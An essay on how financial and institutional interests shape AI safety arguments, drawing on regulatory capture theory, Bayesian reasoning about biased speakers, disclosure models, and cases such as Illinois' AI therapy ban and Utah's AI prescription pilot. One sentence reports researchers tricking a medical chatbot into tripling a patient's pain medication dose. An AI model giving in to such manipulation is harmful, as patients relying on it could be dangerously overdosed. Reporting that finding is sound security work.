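# Who Gains from Slowing AI, and How to Judge Safety Arguments from Interested Parties

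## Who gains when AI is slowed and who gains when it is not

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, ranging from bad medical advice to systems that escape human control. Much of the public argument about it concerns speed. Some people want companies to train more powerful models more slowly, or to keep finished models out of certain uses until someone has tested them. Others think delay leads to avoidable deaths, loses money, and gives rivals abroad an advantage. Governments have to choose, mostly on the advice of people who stand to gain or lose money or influence from the decision.

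Nearly all informed speakers have an interest, meaning that they stand to gain or lose money, market share, jobs, power or standing if people believe a claim or adopt a rule. The engineers who understand the largest models best work for the companies that sell them. Campaigners against fast AI development depend on donors who fear it. Outside AI, doctors know what can go wrong with a prescription, and they earn money by writing prescriptions. Discarding everyone with an interest would leave a listener with hardly any informed speakers, but a listener who ignores interests altogether will eventually believe something mainly because someone gained by saying it.

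### Capture, coalitions and rivals' costs

Economists studied this problem long before AI was an industry. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He reasoned that a cash subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it, and that an industry gains more from rules that keep newcomers out or handicap substitute products.

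Stigler's example was the competition between American railroads and trucks. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Stigler found that limits were looser in states where farmers owned more trucks, where highways were better, and where the average rail haul was long enough that trucks posed little threat to railroads.

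Stigler's evidence for his theory is weaker than its fame suggests. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that states with long rail hauls may have had fewer people per square mile. Heavy trucks would then have endangered fewer people, and a legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same weight limits. They add that Stigler assumed a conflict between private interests and the public interest without showing that one existed. He also never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though the phrase is now associated with it.

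People now use "regulatory capture" for almost any rule a company likes. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve it for cases where an industry intentionally and repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture then has to say what the public interest was, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's deliberate actions caused an appreciable part of that shift. Showing a motive is not enough, and neither is showing a profit, because every rule redistributes income and so benefits someone. The public interest is usually the hardest part to establish. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes a legislature has passed, but this helps less in a field like AI, where legislators are still arguing over what the statutes should be.

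By this definition, ordinary lobbying is not capture. A firm that tells a legislator what a bill would cost, and wins an amendment that makes compliance cheaper without making anyone less safe, has not harmed the public. A good rule is also not capture just because someone profits from it, as seat belt makers do from a law that requires seat belts.

The definition also covers cases where an industry gets a needed rule weakened or dropped, which critics of regulation tend to leave out. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and they think most of the recent complaints about capture are really about it. Unions and activists can capture a regulator too. Capture also comes in degrees, so a rule that an industry has skewed somewhat in its favor may still serve the public better than no rule.

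Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, was surprised that companies sometimes feared losing costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this using the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day. They could benefit without the two groups ever meeting or the Baptists saying anything dishonest.

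The factual part of a safety argument is the hazard claim, that something causes harm of a given kind, size and likelihood. The bootlegger's profit has no bearing on whether Sunday drinking does harm. It is more relevant to the remedy claim, that a particular rule or delay is the right response. Of the several ways to reduce Sunday drinking, closing every legal seller is the one that the bootlegger also supports.

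A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule also raises its rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, modelled a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. If the small firms' costs go up, they produce less, the price rises, and the dominant firm sells at the higher price. Its profit rises whenever the price it can get for its old output rises by more than its average cost.

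In their model, that price rise equals the increase in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) divided by 1 + e / (s × (1 − m)), where e measures how strongly customers cut back when the price rises, s measures how strongly the small firms expand, and m is the dominant firm's market share. If e is 0.5, s is 1 and m is one half, the divisor is 2. A rule that adds $10 to the small firms' marginal cost then raises the price by $5, and the dominant firm gains if its own cost per unit rises by less than $5. Unlike a price war, the tactic requires no period of losses, and it is profitable even if no rival goes out of business. Salop and Scheffman mention mandatory product standards as one way to raise rivals' costs, since a standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to a firm that already meets it.

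### The same bill for a small firm and a large one

Audits, safety reports and the staff to write them can cost about the same whatever the size of the company, so a rule could cost every AI developer, say, $5 million a year.

| Annual revenue | Cost of the rule | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $5 million | 25% |
| $20 billion | $5 million | 0.025% |

Relative to revenue, the burden on the small firm is a thousand times heavier. It also works differently from the costs in Salop and Scheffman's equations. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the older theory dealt mainly with variable costs, whereas a flat annual sum does not change the cost of serving one more customer. The harm comes from driving small firms out or deterring people from starting them.

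The large firm would not necessarily gain from the rule. Say it keeps 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. If the small firm closed and all its customers moved to the large firm, the large firm would earn another $4 million, which is $1 million less than the rule costs it. To profit, it would need the rule to remove several such rivals, or one that was about to grow very fast. If the rule exempts firms with revenue under, say, $100 million, the small firm pays nothing, and the large firm pays to comply without gaining any customers. So whether a compliance cost protects incumbents, the firms already established in a market, depends a good deal on where the exemption ends and how many serious challengers are just above it.

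The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, has applied these theories to AI. It casts safety advocates as the Baptists, many of them "undoubtedly sincere", and the big developers as the bootleggers. The lead has passed among five or six companies, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023, so the big developers have good reason to want protection from competition.

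This is a persuasive account of motive, but it falls well short of what Carpenter and Moss ask for because it does not identify a rule that developers have bent away from the public interest. The institute also presents its argument as holding however large the risks are, which seems wrong. Even slight capture could make a rule worse than no rule if the risks are small, but a clumsy rule that favours incumbents might still be worth having if they are very large.

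### What each party stands to gain or lose

"Slowing AI" can mean slower training, where companies take longer to build more capable models. It can also mean slower deployment, where existing models reach customers later or for fewer uses. Or it can mean stricter rules, such as tests, licences and liability for accidents, which may not slow AI much. The same party can want one of these and fear another. How a party makes its money helps predict which, though many individuals are exceptions.

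For the leading frontier developers, the companies whose models are the most capable at the time, the effect of slowing AI depends on how it is done. If everyone trained more slowly, they would keep their lead for longer and spend less on computing to keep it. If a cap applied only to the most capable models, their lead would shrink. Slower deployment hurts them because they have already paid for models they cannot yet sell. Reporting and testing rules cost little relative to their revenue and may reassure nervous customers. Liability could cost them more, because plaintiffs have more reason to sue a rich company.

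A trailing developer would prefer the cap to the general freeze, because the freeze would keep it behind the leader while the cap would let it catch up. Slower deployment also helps it if its own product isn't ready. Fixed compliance costs burden it more than the leader, so it has a reason to call a rule regulatory capture whether or not that is true.

Open-weight developers publish their models' trained parameters for anyone to download and run. They gain when closed companies train more slowly, because the gap between open and closed models narrows, and when closed companies hold products back, because some of the waiting customers will download an open model instead. But open-weight developers cannot recall a release or monitor how people use it, so a rule that requires developers to monitor use or withdraw a dangerous model could amount to a ban on publishing weights.

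Chip makers sell hardware for both training and running models, so they lose sales if either slows. Rules about who may buy chips certainly affect them, though rules about testing models barely do. Investors' interests depend on what they own. A fund with a large stake in the leading developer benefits, as the developer does, from high barriers to entry, while a fund that has backed forty start-ups is hurt by them because each start-up has to overcome them. Both funds lose if a slowdown prevents the growth they invested for.

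Slowing the training of new models changes little for licensed professions and unions in the near term, because existing models can already do part of their members' work. Deploying those models threatens fees and jobs. A rule that a licensed person must check each output would replace some of the lost work with paid checking. Some members may welcome deployment, since a doctor with too many patients, for example, may be glad to hand over routine work.

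Copyright holders, such as publishers, authors and film studios, can have less reason to slow AI training once they have sold a licence. Before the sale, the threat of halting a training run gives them leverage. Afterwards, they gain from more training if they are paid by use. Slower deployment protects them from AI-generated substitutes both before and after the sale. A rule that makes developers disclose their training data also helps them bring lawsuits, whether or not it improves safety.

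A government with leading developers in its country gets tax revenue, jobs and military capability from fast training and wide deployment. A government without them gains if the leading developers comply with a slowdown in training, but slower deployment may keep useful products from its own citizens. A disaster would harm both. Stricter rules give a regulator more staff and authority, but a department in the same government that courts investment may lose a company to another country.

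Safety nonprofits often ask for slower training, and their income and influence tend to grow as people become more afraid of AI. Rules that require outside testing create paid work for some of them. Slower deployment may be what they asked for, but it also leaves them fewer incidents to cite and fewer products to study. Their donors may have different stakes. A donor who owns shares in an AI company could lose money if a campaign succeeds, or make money if it mostly hurts that company's rivals. The holdings of donors to groups that campaign against regulation matter just as much.

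### Therapists in Illinois, doctors in Utah

The interests are unusually easy to see in health care. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, signed into law in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they may not let it talk with clients therapeutically, make treatment decisions on its own or detect emotions. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

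The state's licensing department (IDFPR) worked on the law with lawmakers and the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-IL). In IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), officials said the law would protect patients from unqualified AI products and protect the jobs of the state's thousands of behavioural health providers. NASW-IL (2025) called the law "a win for our profession, for our clients", and thanked the state's medical society and the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois for their support. Both chambers had passed the law unanimously.

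The hazard was real. The department cited a chatbot that recommended methamphetamine to a fictional former addict, and the social workers cited another that told a user to commit suicide. These cases don't show how often chatbots give such advice, or whether their users do worse than people who get no therapy, which is the comparison that matters where therapists are scarce.

The remedy raises more doubt, because the act has no procedure for approving an AI system that does well in trials, yet it exempts religious counselling and peer support, which people without a licence may provide. Someone concerned only with the quality of care might have drawn the line differently. Still, this falls short of capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. The profession acted deliberately and got what it wanted, but we lack evidence that the act has left Illinois residents worse off.

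In Utah, by contrast, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax rules for companies that use AI, agreed to let a start-up called Doctronic renew prescriptions with software. The pilot covers 190 common drugs, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026); it excludes painkillers, injectables and ADHD drugs, and a human doctor must have written the first prescription. In the first phase, physicians check every decision before it reaches a pharmacy, and in the next they would check only afterwards, as KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) explains. State and federal law would not normally allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*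 (2026).

State officials said the pilot would cut costs, prevent missed doses and relieve overstretched rural clinics. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact and urged the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, asked the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

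Security researchers tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication. But Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) notes that the Utah system has some safeguards of its own.

None of the parties is neutral, since doctors can charge for the visits that renewals require, Doctronic hopes to make those visits unnecessary, and the AI office looks good if the pilot works. But parts of the argument can be judged without considering those interests. Alan Smith, who chairs the medical board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the list of drugs includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since being prescribed them. Zach Boyd, who heads the AI office, said that Doctronic had so far been too cautious and often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors. Both could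 be right, because software can refer too many easy cases and still miss an ulcer. It would help if the state published how many renewals the reviewing physicians blocked in the opening phase, and why.

By October the state had gone further, letting another company, Nolla Health, issue first-time prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month and with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had also joined the state's experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The medical profession therefore doesn't have a single interest. A health system pays for its doctors' time, so it views a machine that saves some of that time differently than the doctors do.

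### Deception, sincere bias and selection

If an AI company announces that its new model is safe to release, the company's interest could have distorted the announcement in more than one way.

A manager may have seen a bad test result and hidden it. Such deliberate deception tends to leave traces that a court or a whistleblower can find.

An engineer may have run a test, seen the model fail, decided that the set-up was faulty, and rerun the test until the model passed. The engineer sincerely believes the result, so a search for lies will not uncover the bias. Experiments have measured this kind of bias. Setting the number of test runs in advance would help more than looking for lies.

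Selection can skew opinion within an organization even when everyone there is honest and reasons well. Suppose that, of 100 qualified researchers, 50 think the risk from advanced AI is low and 50 think it is high. All of the first group are willing to work for an AI company, but only 10 of the second are. If the company hires everyone who is willing, 50 of its 60 researchers, or 83 percent, will think the risk is low. Promotion can filter them by opinion again. A poll of the staff is therefore weak evidence about the risk. The same is true at a safety nonprofit, because people who conclude that the danger is small will probably look for other work.

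This can happen without a profit motive or a company paying for it. *In Defense of the Revolving Door* (Wang, 2026) discusses a study of American immigration agencies by the legal scholar Shalini Bhargava Ray. Ray suspects that the Department of Homeland Security attracts state and local police officers and that these recruits push it towards maximum enforcement.

Bias and selection also don't fit the strict definition of capture well. Carpenter and Moss discuss "cultural capture", in which officials who deal with an industry every day come to think like the people in it, perhaps without noticing. They count this as capture only if the firms intended the change and it harmed the public. An AI regulator could hire most of its experts from AI companies, because few other people understand the systems, and gradually adopt those companies' view of the risks without anyone intending it.

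## What a speaker's interest shows about an argument

The Illinois social workers gain when the state keeps AI out of therapy, but that doesn't show that their warnings about chatbots are untrue. They would gain from the law whether chatbots gave good or bad advice. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to accept or reject a claim because of where it came from instead of the reasons for it. When the objection is to the speaker's circumstances, such as a job or a shareholding, they also call it a circumstantial ad hominem.

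The novelist C. S. Lewis thought the habit so common that he named it Bulverism. His 1940s essay on it, collected in *God in the Dock*, describes the imaginary Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver realised that he would never need to refute anybody, because he could assume that his opponents were wrong and explain what had led them astray.

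Lewis imagines that he has done his accounts and believes he has a large balance at the bank. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, someone has to check his arithmetic, and his psychology becomes relevant only if the arithmetic is wrong. He also noticed that both sides of a dispute can use Bulver's method of explaining an opponent's belief by his motives. A critic can say that AI companies call their models safe because they sell them, and a company can answer that safety groups call the models dangerous because frightened donors give more. Both may be right about the motives, but that doesn't show whether the models are dangerous.

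Lewis went a little too far when he wrote that examining his state of mind could never lead to any conclusion about the balance. That is fair if we can check the accounts. But if we can't, and we know that he has overstated his balance on four of the last five occasions, we have good reason to doubt him.

The opposite mistake is to take an interested party's word at face value. Turning to a third party doesn't fully solve the problem, because certifiers and financial analysts have complicated incentives of their own, as Della Vigna and Gentzkow point out in *Persuasion*.

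Tai (2019) argues in *Harnessing Industry Influence* that industries pay to produce information because they hope it will influence the rules, so a regulator who blocks that influence also loses some of the information. But the information industry volunteers is seldom enough. *Seeking Truth for Power* (2004) emphasises that regulators also need facts that companies would rather keep to themselves.

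### Testimony and argument

A warning can be testimony ("I have studied this and it is dangerous") or an argument whose steps the listener can check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning now best known for wanting to halt advanced AI, explains why the difference matters in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He compares a famous geologist with a fourteen-year-old delinquent. If each makes a claim about rocks without supporting it, it is reasonable to believe the geologist. If both then present equally good technical cases, with references that check out, the geologist keeps a minor advantage at best.

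The reason is that experts' beliefs are normally a sign of something else. If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and experts who see the evidence come to believe the claim. A listener who knows only what the expert believes can infer that some evidence probably exists. A listener who has examined all the evidence has no more use for that inference. In symbols,

P(claim | argument, expert) = P(claim | argument)

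where P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. Yudkowsky's comparison is a sprinkler that runs for part of the night. Knowing that it is night makes a slippery sidewalk more likely, but once someone can see that the sprinkler is running, the hour adds nothing.

A speaker's profits, like the geologist's fame, should matter little if the argument is complete and the listener can follow it. In the Utah dispute, anyone can look up the medical board chair's point about blood thinners and ulcers, and it would be just as true if the chair owned a clinic that made its money from renewals. The AI office's claim that the software had been too cautious rests on the pilot's records, so a listener who hasn't seen them has to ask what the office would have said if the records had been worse.

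Yudkowsky concedes that we can never judge an argument entirely apart from the speaker's authority. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging a step may take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that people rarely present full technical arguments, and that the arguments they do present are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people still defer to authority too much when they could partly evaluate the arguments.

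A commenter writing seventeen years later was less sure, noting that popular cranks do well with audiences who wrongly believe they can follow the technical details. A single flaw can invalidate an argument, and someone who has checked only half of it may have missed that flaw. Yudkowsky himself cited global warming as a subject where checking the evidence personally would give worse results than choosing an authority to trust.

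Much of the evidence about AI is private and hard to check. For example, a frontier developer might announce that its new model gives no useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and it might have a very good reason to keep the test questions secret. Outsiders can check whether the published reasoning is consistent, but they have to take the developer's word for the rest, so the developer's interest matters there.

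### How far a warning should move a listener

A listener can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence, to work out how much a speaker's interest matters. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance that some hazard is serious, and then hears a warning. How far the warning should change that estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the warning if the hazard is serious divided by its probability if the hazard is not serious.

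Take a speaker with nothing at stake, who would warn with probability 0.8 if the hazard were serious and 0.1 if it were not. Out of 1,000 hazards like this one, 300 would be serious, and the speaker would warn about 240 of them. The speaker would also warn about 70 of the 700 that are not serious. So 240 of the 310 warnings would be correct, and the listener should now put the chance at about 77 percent. The same sum for other speakers, with equally invented probabilities, gives these figures:

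| Speaker | Warns if serious | Warns if not serious | Likelihood ratio | Chance after a warning | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing at stake | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 77% | 9% |
| Profits from delay | 0.95 | 0.8 | about 1.2 | 34% | 10% |
| Loses by warning | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 90% | 21% |

A speaker who profits from delay warns about nearly everything, so one more warning raises the listener's estimate of the danger only slightly, from 30 to 34 percent. The speaker's interest makes the warning weaker evidence of danger, but doesn't make it evidence of safety, so it is a mistake to hear a union or an incumbent raise the alarm and conclude that the product must be fine.

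Silence from the same speaker is much more informative. A speaker who gains from alarm but says nothing has probably looked for a problem and found none, so the chance that there is one drops to about 10 percent. This assumes that the speaker knew about the hazard and had an occasion to mention it.

The same holds in reverse for a company that profits from speed. Suppose it would call its product safe with 95 percent probability if the product were safe, and 80 percent if it were seriously hazardous. Its reassurance lowers the listener's estimate of the chance of serious hazard only from 30 percent to about 27 percent. If the company declines to call the product safe, the estimate rises to 63 percent.

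A warning is evidence of safety only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the hazard is not serious than when it is. This could happen if, for example, an established manufacturer used the same chemical as a newcomer whose product was awaiting approval. If the chemical were harmless, calling for an inquiry would delay the newcomer for a year and do the manufacturer little harm. If it were dangerous, the inquiry would end in a ban on both products, so the manufacturer would keep quiet. Anyone who treats a warning as evidence of safety needs to show that the speaker has incentives like these.

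The weight of several speakers' agreement depends on how they came to agree. If five companies that profit from delay had each investigated a hazard separately, their warnings would raise a listener's estimate that the hazard is real from 30 percent to about 50. If they are all repeating a statement that their trade association drafted, the five warnings count as one and raise the estimate only to 34 percent.

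In real disputes nobody knows these probabilities exactly, though researchers have measured how much funding shifts study findings in some fields. The result for the speaker who profits from delay depends heavily on how often that speaker raises false alarms. If the probability of a false alarm were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the listener's estimate after the warning would be 45 percent. A group's record of past warnings is therefore more useful than a general impression that it is biased.

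### Five results out of twenty

A speaker can mislead without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to report. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, both equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose those flips. Working it out for three possible rules gives very different answers:

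| How the speaker chose what to report | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Settled on flips 4, 6 and 9 before seeing any results | 89% |
| Picked any three heads, and would have stayed silent with fewer | 59% |
| Reported every flip that came up heads | 6% |

Under the last rule, the seven flips that the speaker did not mention must all have been tails.

Test results from an AI company raise the same problem. Suppose a safe model has an 80 percent chance of passing each of several independent tests, a dangerous model has a 40 percent chance, and the listener again starts by putting the chance of danger at 30 percent. The company announces that its model passed five tests. If it ran only those five, a safe model is 32 times as likely as a dangerous one to produce these results, and the chance of danger falls to about 1 percent.

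But the company may have run twenty tests and published only five of the passes. A safe model would almost certainly pass at least five of the twenty, and a dangerous one would do so about 95 percent of the time. The announcement should then lower the listener's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous only from 30 percent to 29, even though everything in it is true. A safety group can just as easily publish only failures, since even a safe model would fail about four tests in twenty, enough for an alarming press release.

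Throwing out all selected evidence for this reason would be a mistake. Yudkowsky warns that "that argument was filtered" can become an excuse for ignoring anything unwelcome. People who follow a dispute closely enough to be annoyed by an argument usually know their own side's best arguments already. They have no reason to imagine that there is further support for their view, so the unwelcome evidence still counts. A newcomer who has heard only one side has more reason to be suspicious.

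The strength of an advocate's case is also informative. In the comments on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, one reader proposed that listeners should lower their estimate as soon as they learn that a hired advocate is about to speak, to allow for the coming bias. Another replied with the example of an advocate struck by lightning after the opening sentence. Listeners have learned little about the evidence at that point, so their estimate should barely change. Yudkowsky himself argued that the estimate should rise with each point the advocate makes and drop sharply when the advocate stops, because stopping suggests that the advocate has no more points. If a well-funded industry has had years to make its case and has produced three weak studies, their weakness is evidence against the industry's position.

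### Cheap talk, disclosure and rival advocates

What a sensible listener can learn from an interested speaker depends first on whether anyone can check the speaker's claims. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied the case where nobody can check and lying carries no penalty, which economists call cheap talk. They found that the better-informed party reports only a range that contains the truth, rather than exactly what it knows.

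A version of their standard example shows why. Suppose a hazard's severity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the hazard is severe. A campaigner knows the severity and wants rules 10 points stricter than that. If the regulator believed any number it heard, the campaigner would report a severity of 50 as 60. A regulator that expected this would subtract 10, a campaigner who expected the subtraction would add 20, and the numbers would soon be useless.

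The campaigner can still credibly send a vaguer message, reporting only whether the severity is below or above 30. The regulator then sets strictness at the middle of the reported range, which is 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". When the severity is exactly 30, the campaigner would like a strictness of 40, which is equally far from both, so the campaigner has no reason to lie when the severity is above or below 30. The alarming message covers 70 points of the scale and the calming one only 30. If the campaigner wanted rules just 2 points stricter than the regulator did, the messages could distinguish as many as five ranges. If the difference were 25 points or more, the campaigner couldn't convey anything.

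Listeners can learn more from speakers whose aims are close to their own. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that talk can reveal everything when the two sides want the same outcome and nothing when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that "our internal tests were reassuring", and nobody outside can see the tests. Both want to avoid a catastrophe, so the statement isn't worthless. But they may disagree a good deal about how much delay a small risk justifies, and that limits how precise the developer can credibly be.

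*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) models a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but can't falsify them, perhaps because the law punishes false advertising or because buyers can test the product. Surprisingly, the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters to the buyer.

Suppose three companies have models that fail a safety test 1, 5 and 9 percent of the time. If all three keep quiet, customers assume the average, 5 percent, for each. The best company therefore gains by publishing its 1 percent. Customers then assume 7 percent for the other two, so the middle company publishes too. Only the worst company is still silent, and customers can infer that its rate is 9 percent. This works even if customers trust none of the companies, as long as they assume the worst about whatever a company leaves out.

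Milgrom's result holds only if publishing costs nothing and customers notice when a company is holding something back. The second condition often fails with AI. A company may be silent because it never ran the test, and if many companies are in that position, one with a bad result can hide among them. The company that published five passes out of twenty tests relied on nobody knowing about the other fifteen. A customer who knew about them, and knew that the company was free to report them all, would assume the missing fifteen were failures. Requiring companies to register tests before running them would therefore help, even if the rule did not define a pass.

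The result also weakens when buyers can absorb only some of the seller's findings. In Milgrom's version of this case, the seller reports its best findings, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. Companies can exploit this limit. According to the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, American administrative law does nothing to control the flow of information to agencies and gives participants reasons to overwhelm them with technical detail. Some of the people affected by a rule then can't afford to take part.

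*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats lying without penalty and enforced honesty as the two ends of a continuum. Most of what companies say about AI safety falls between them. A company can be sued for a false statement in a document for investors, but it usually faces no penalty for an optimistic remark in an interview.

Courts deal with interested speakers by hearing both sides. According to Yudkowsky, the theory is that two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased person, and that one of the two will have a motive to bring up any given piece of evidence. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined whether this works when the evidence is verifiable. They found that competition between the parties may be unnecessary if the decision maker understands the issue, knows what the parties want and is suitably sceptical. If the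 decision maker is naive or poorly informed, competition is generally not enough, but it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or when the decision maker is trying to serve the parties' own welfare.

AI policy often fails to meet these conditions. Two rival developers may disagree about almost everything, yet both would lose if the public learned of a flaw in a training method they share, so neither will mention it. A safety group would be glad to mention it but may not have access to the evidence. A hearing can bring out the truth only if someone there knows the relevant fact and wants the decision it supports, and inviting opponents with strong opinions doesn't guarantee that.

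### A sacrifice that pays

As a rough rule, listeners trust people who make statements against interest, which are statements that hurt the speaker if others believe them. In the table, the warning from the speaker who loses by warning raised the listener's estimate from 30 to 90 percent, more than the disinterested speaker's warning did, because people rarely hurt themselves to spread a false alarm.

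Recent theory supports the rule. *Environmental Regulation Informed by Biased Stakeholders* (Ambec and Coria, 2026) models a regulator who consults firms, environmental groups and other bodies, and finds that the regulator follows advice that goes against a stakeholder's typical bias. On this view, regulators should listen to a firm that asks for regulation, or to an environmental group that calls a regulation unnecessary.

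A firm's typical bias may not be its bias in a particular case. Firms usually dislike regulation, but some gain from it, like the dominant firm in Salop and Scheffman's model. Suppose a drug company earns $100 million a year from a sleeping pill. It announces that the pill causes dangerous falls in older patients and asks the regulator to ban the pill and any copies. The company seems to be giving up this income to protect the public.

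Suppose, though, that the patent runs out in a year, after which cheap copies will cut the company's profit on the pill to $10 million a year. The company also owns a new sleeping pill with a long patent, which would earn an extra $60 million a year if the old pill were banned. Over ten years, the ban would cost the company $190 million and bring in $600 million. Some critics have suspected that DuPont made a similar calculation when it changed its position on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

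A listener who knew all this would treat the company as a speaker who profits from delay, and would put the chance that its warning is true at 34 percent instead of 90. The pill may still cause falls. Hospital records could show whether it does, and the company's earnings would not change what they show.

Usually the listener only suspects a hidden gain, but even a slight suspicion makes a warning much less convincing. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the speaker secretly profits and a 90 percent chance that the sacrifice is real. The warning then raises the listener's confidence that it is true to only 67 percent. Because people with something to gain warn far more often than people with something to lose, hearing the warning should also raise the listener's suspicion of a hidden gain from 10 percent to about 41 percent.

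Apparently disinterested speakers can have hidden interests too. Lyon and Maxwell's *Astroturf* analyses how a company that lacks credibility can influence what other groups lobby for. But the same 10 percent suspicion lowers the figure for the disinterested speaker much less, from 77 percent to 67, so it removes the whole advantage of having spoken against one's own interest.

The rule is most reliable when the speaker's losses are easy to add up. An engineer who resigns from an AI company to warn about its models, and forfeits shares that were about to become hers, has taken a loss that outsiders can verify. She may gain some fame or a job at a safety group, but a listener can compare those gains with the value of the shares. The net loss is much harder to estimate for a developer that withholds a model because it is too dangerous to sell. The developer loses revenue, but it also frees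 computing capacity for other products and gives investors the impression that the model is extraordinarily powerful.

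## How far money changes findings, as measured in studies

Research on second-hand smoke has measured how often interested authors offered reassurance that turned out to be false. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews of the evidence on whether second-hand smoke causes disease. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

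Barnes and Bero also looked at each article's quality, peer-review status, diseases covered and publication date, but only the tobacco tie predicted the conclusion. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* gives an odds ratio of 88.4 and describes it as "about 90 times more likely", which is easy to misread because the figure compares odds. The odds of a "not harmful" verdict were 29 to 2 among the tied authors and 10 to 65 among the rest. Dividing one by the other gives 94, and adjusting for the other factors brings it to 88. But 94 percent of the tied authors reached that verdict against 13 percent of the others, which is about seven times as many. The odds ratio is also imprecise (anywhere from 16 to 477), because it depends on the two tied authors who reached a different verdict.

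Passive smoking does cause lung cancer and other diseases, so the authors with ties gave false reassurance 94 percent of the time. Even if they would always have called smoke harmless had it been harmless, a listener who saw a 30 percent chance of serious harm should have lowered that estimate only to 29 percent after hearing their verdict. On the same generous assumption, the same verdict from an author without ties could have lowered the estimate to 5 percent.

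### Drugs, devices and meat

The funding effect, the tendency of studies to reach conclusions that suit their funders, is much smaller in medicine. Cochrane, an international network that pools medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. The review drew on 75 papers that each compared studies sponsored by a drug or device maker with studies that had other sponsors.

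| What the papers compared | Sponsored relative to other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy that favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions that favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms that favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
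| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones did. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning clinical trials, still relies on the 1.34 figure. Bero, also the Cochrane review's senior author, called it "definitive evidence" of bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). That is stronger than the review's own ratings, which were moderate quality for the evidence on efficacy and low for the evidence on conclusions. The row on harms matters most for a safety argument, but it rests on four papers whose combined result is compatible with no effect or a large effect in either direction.

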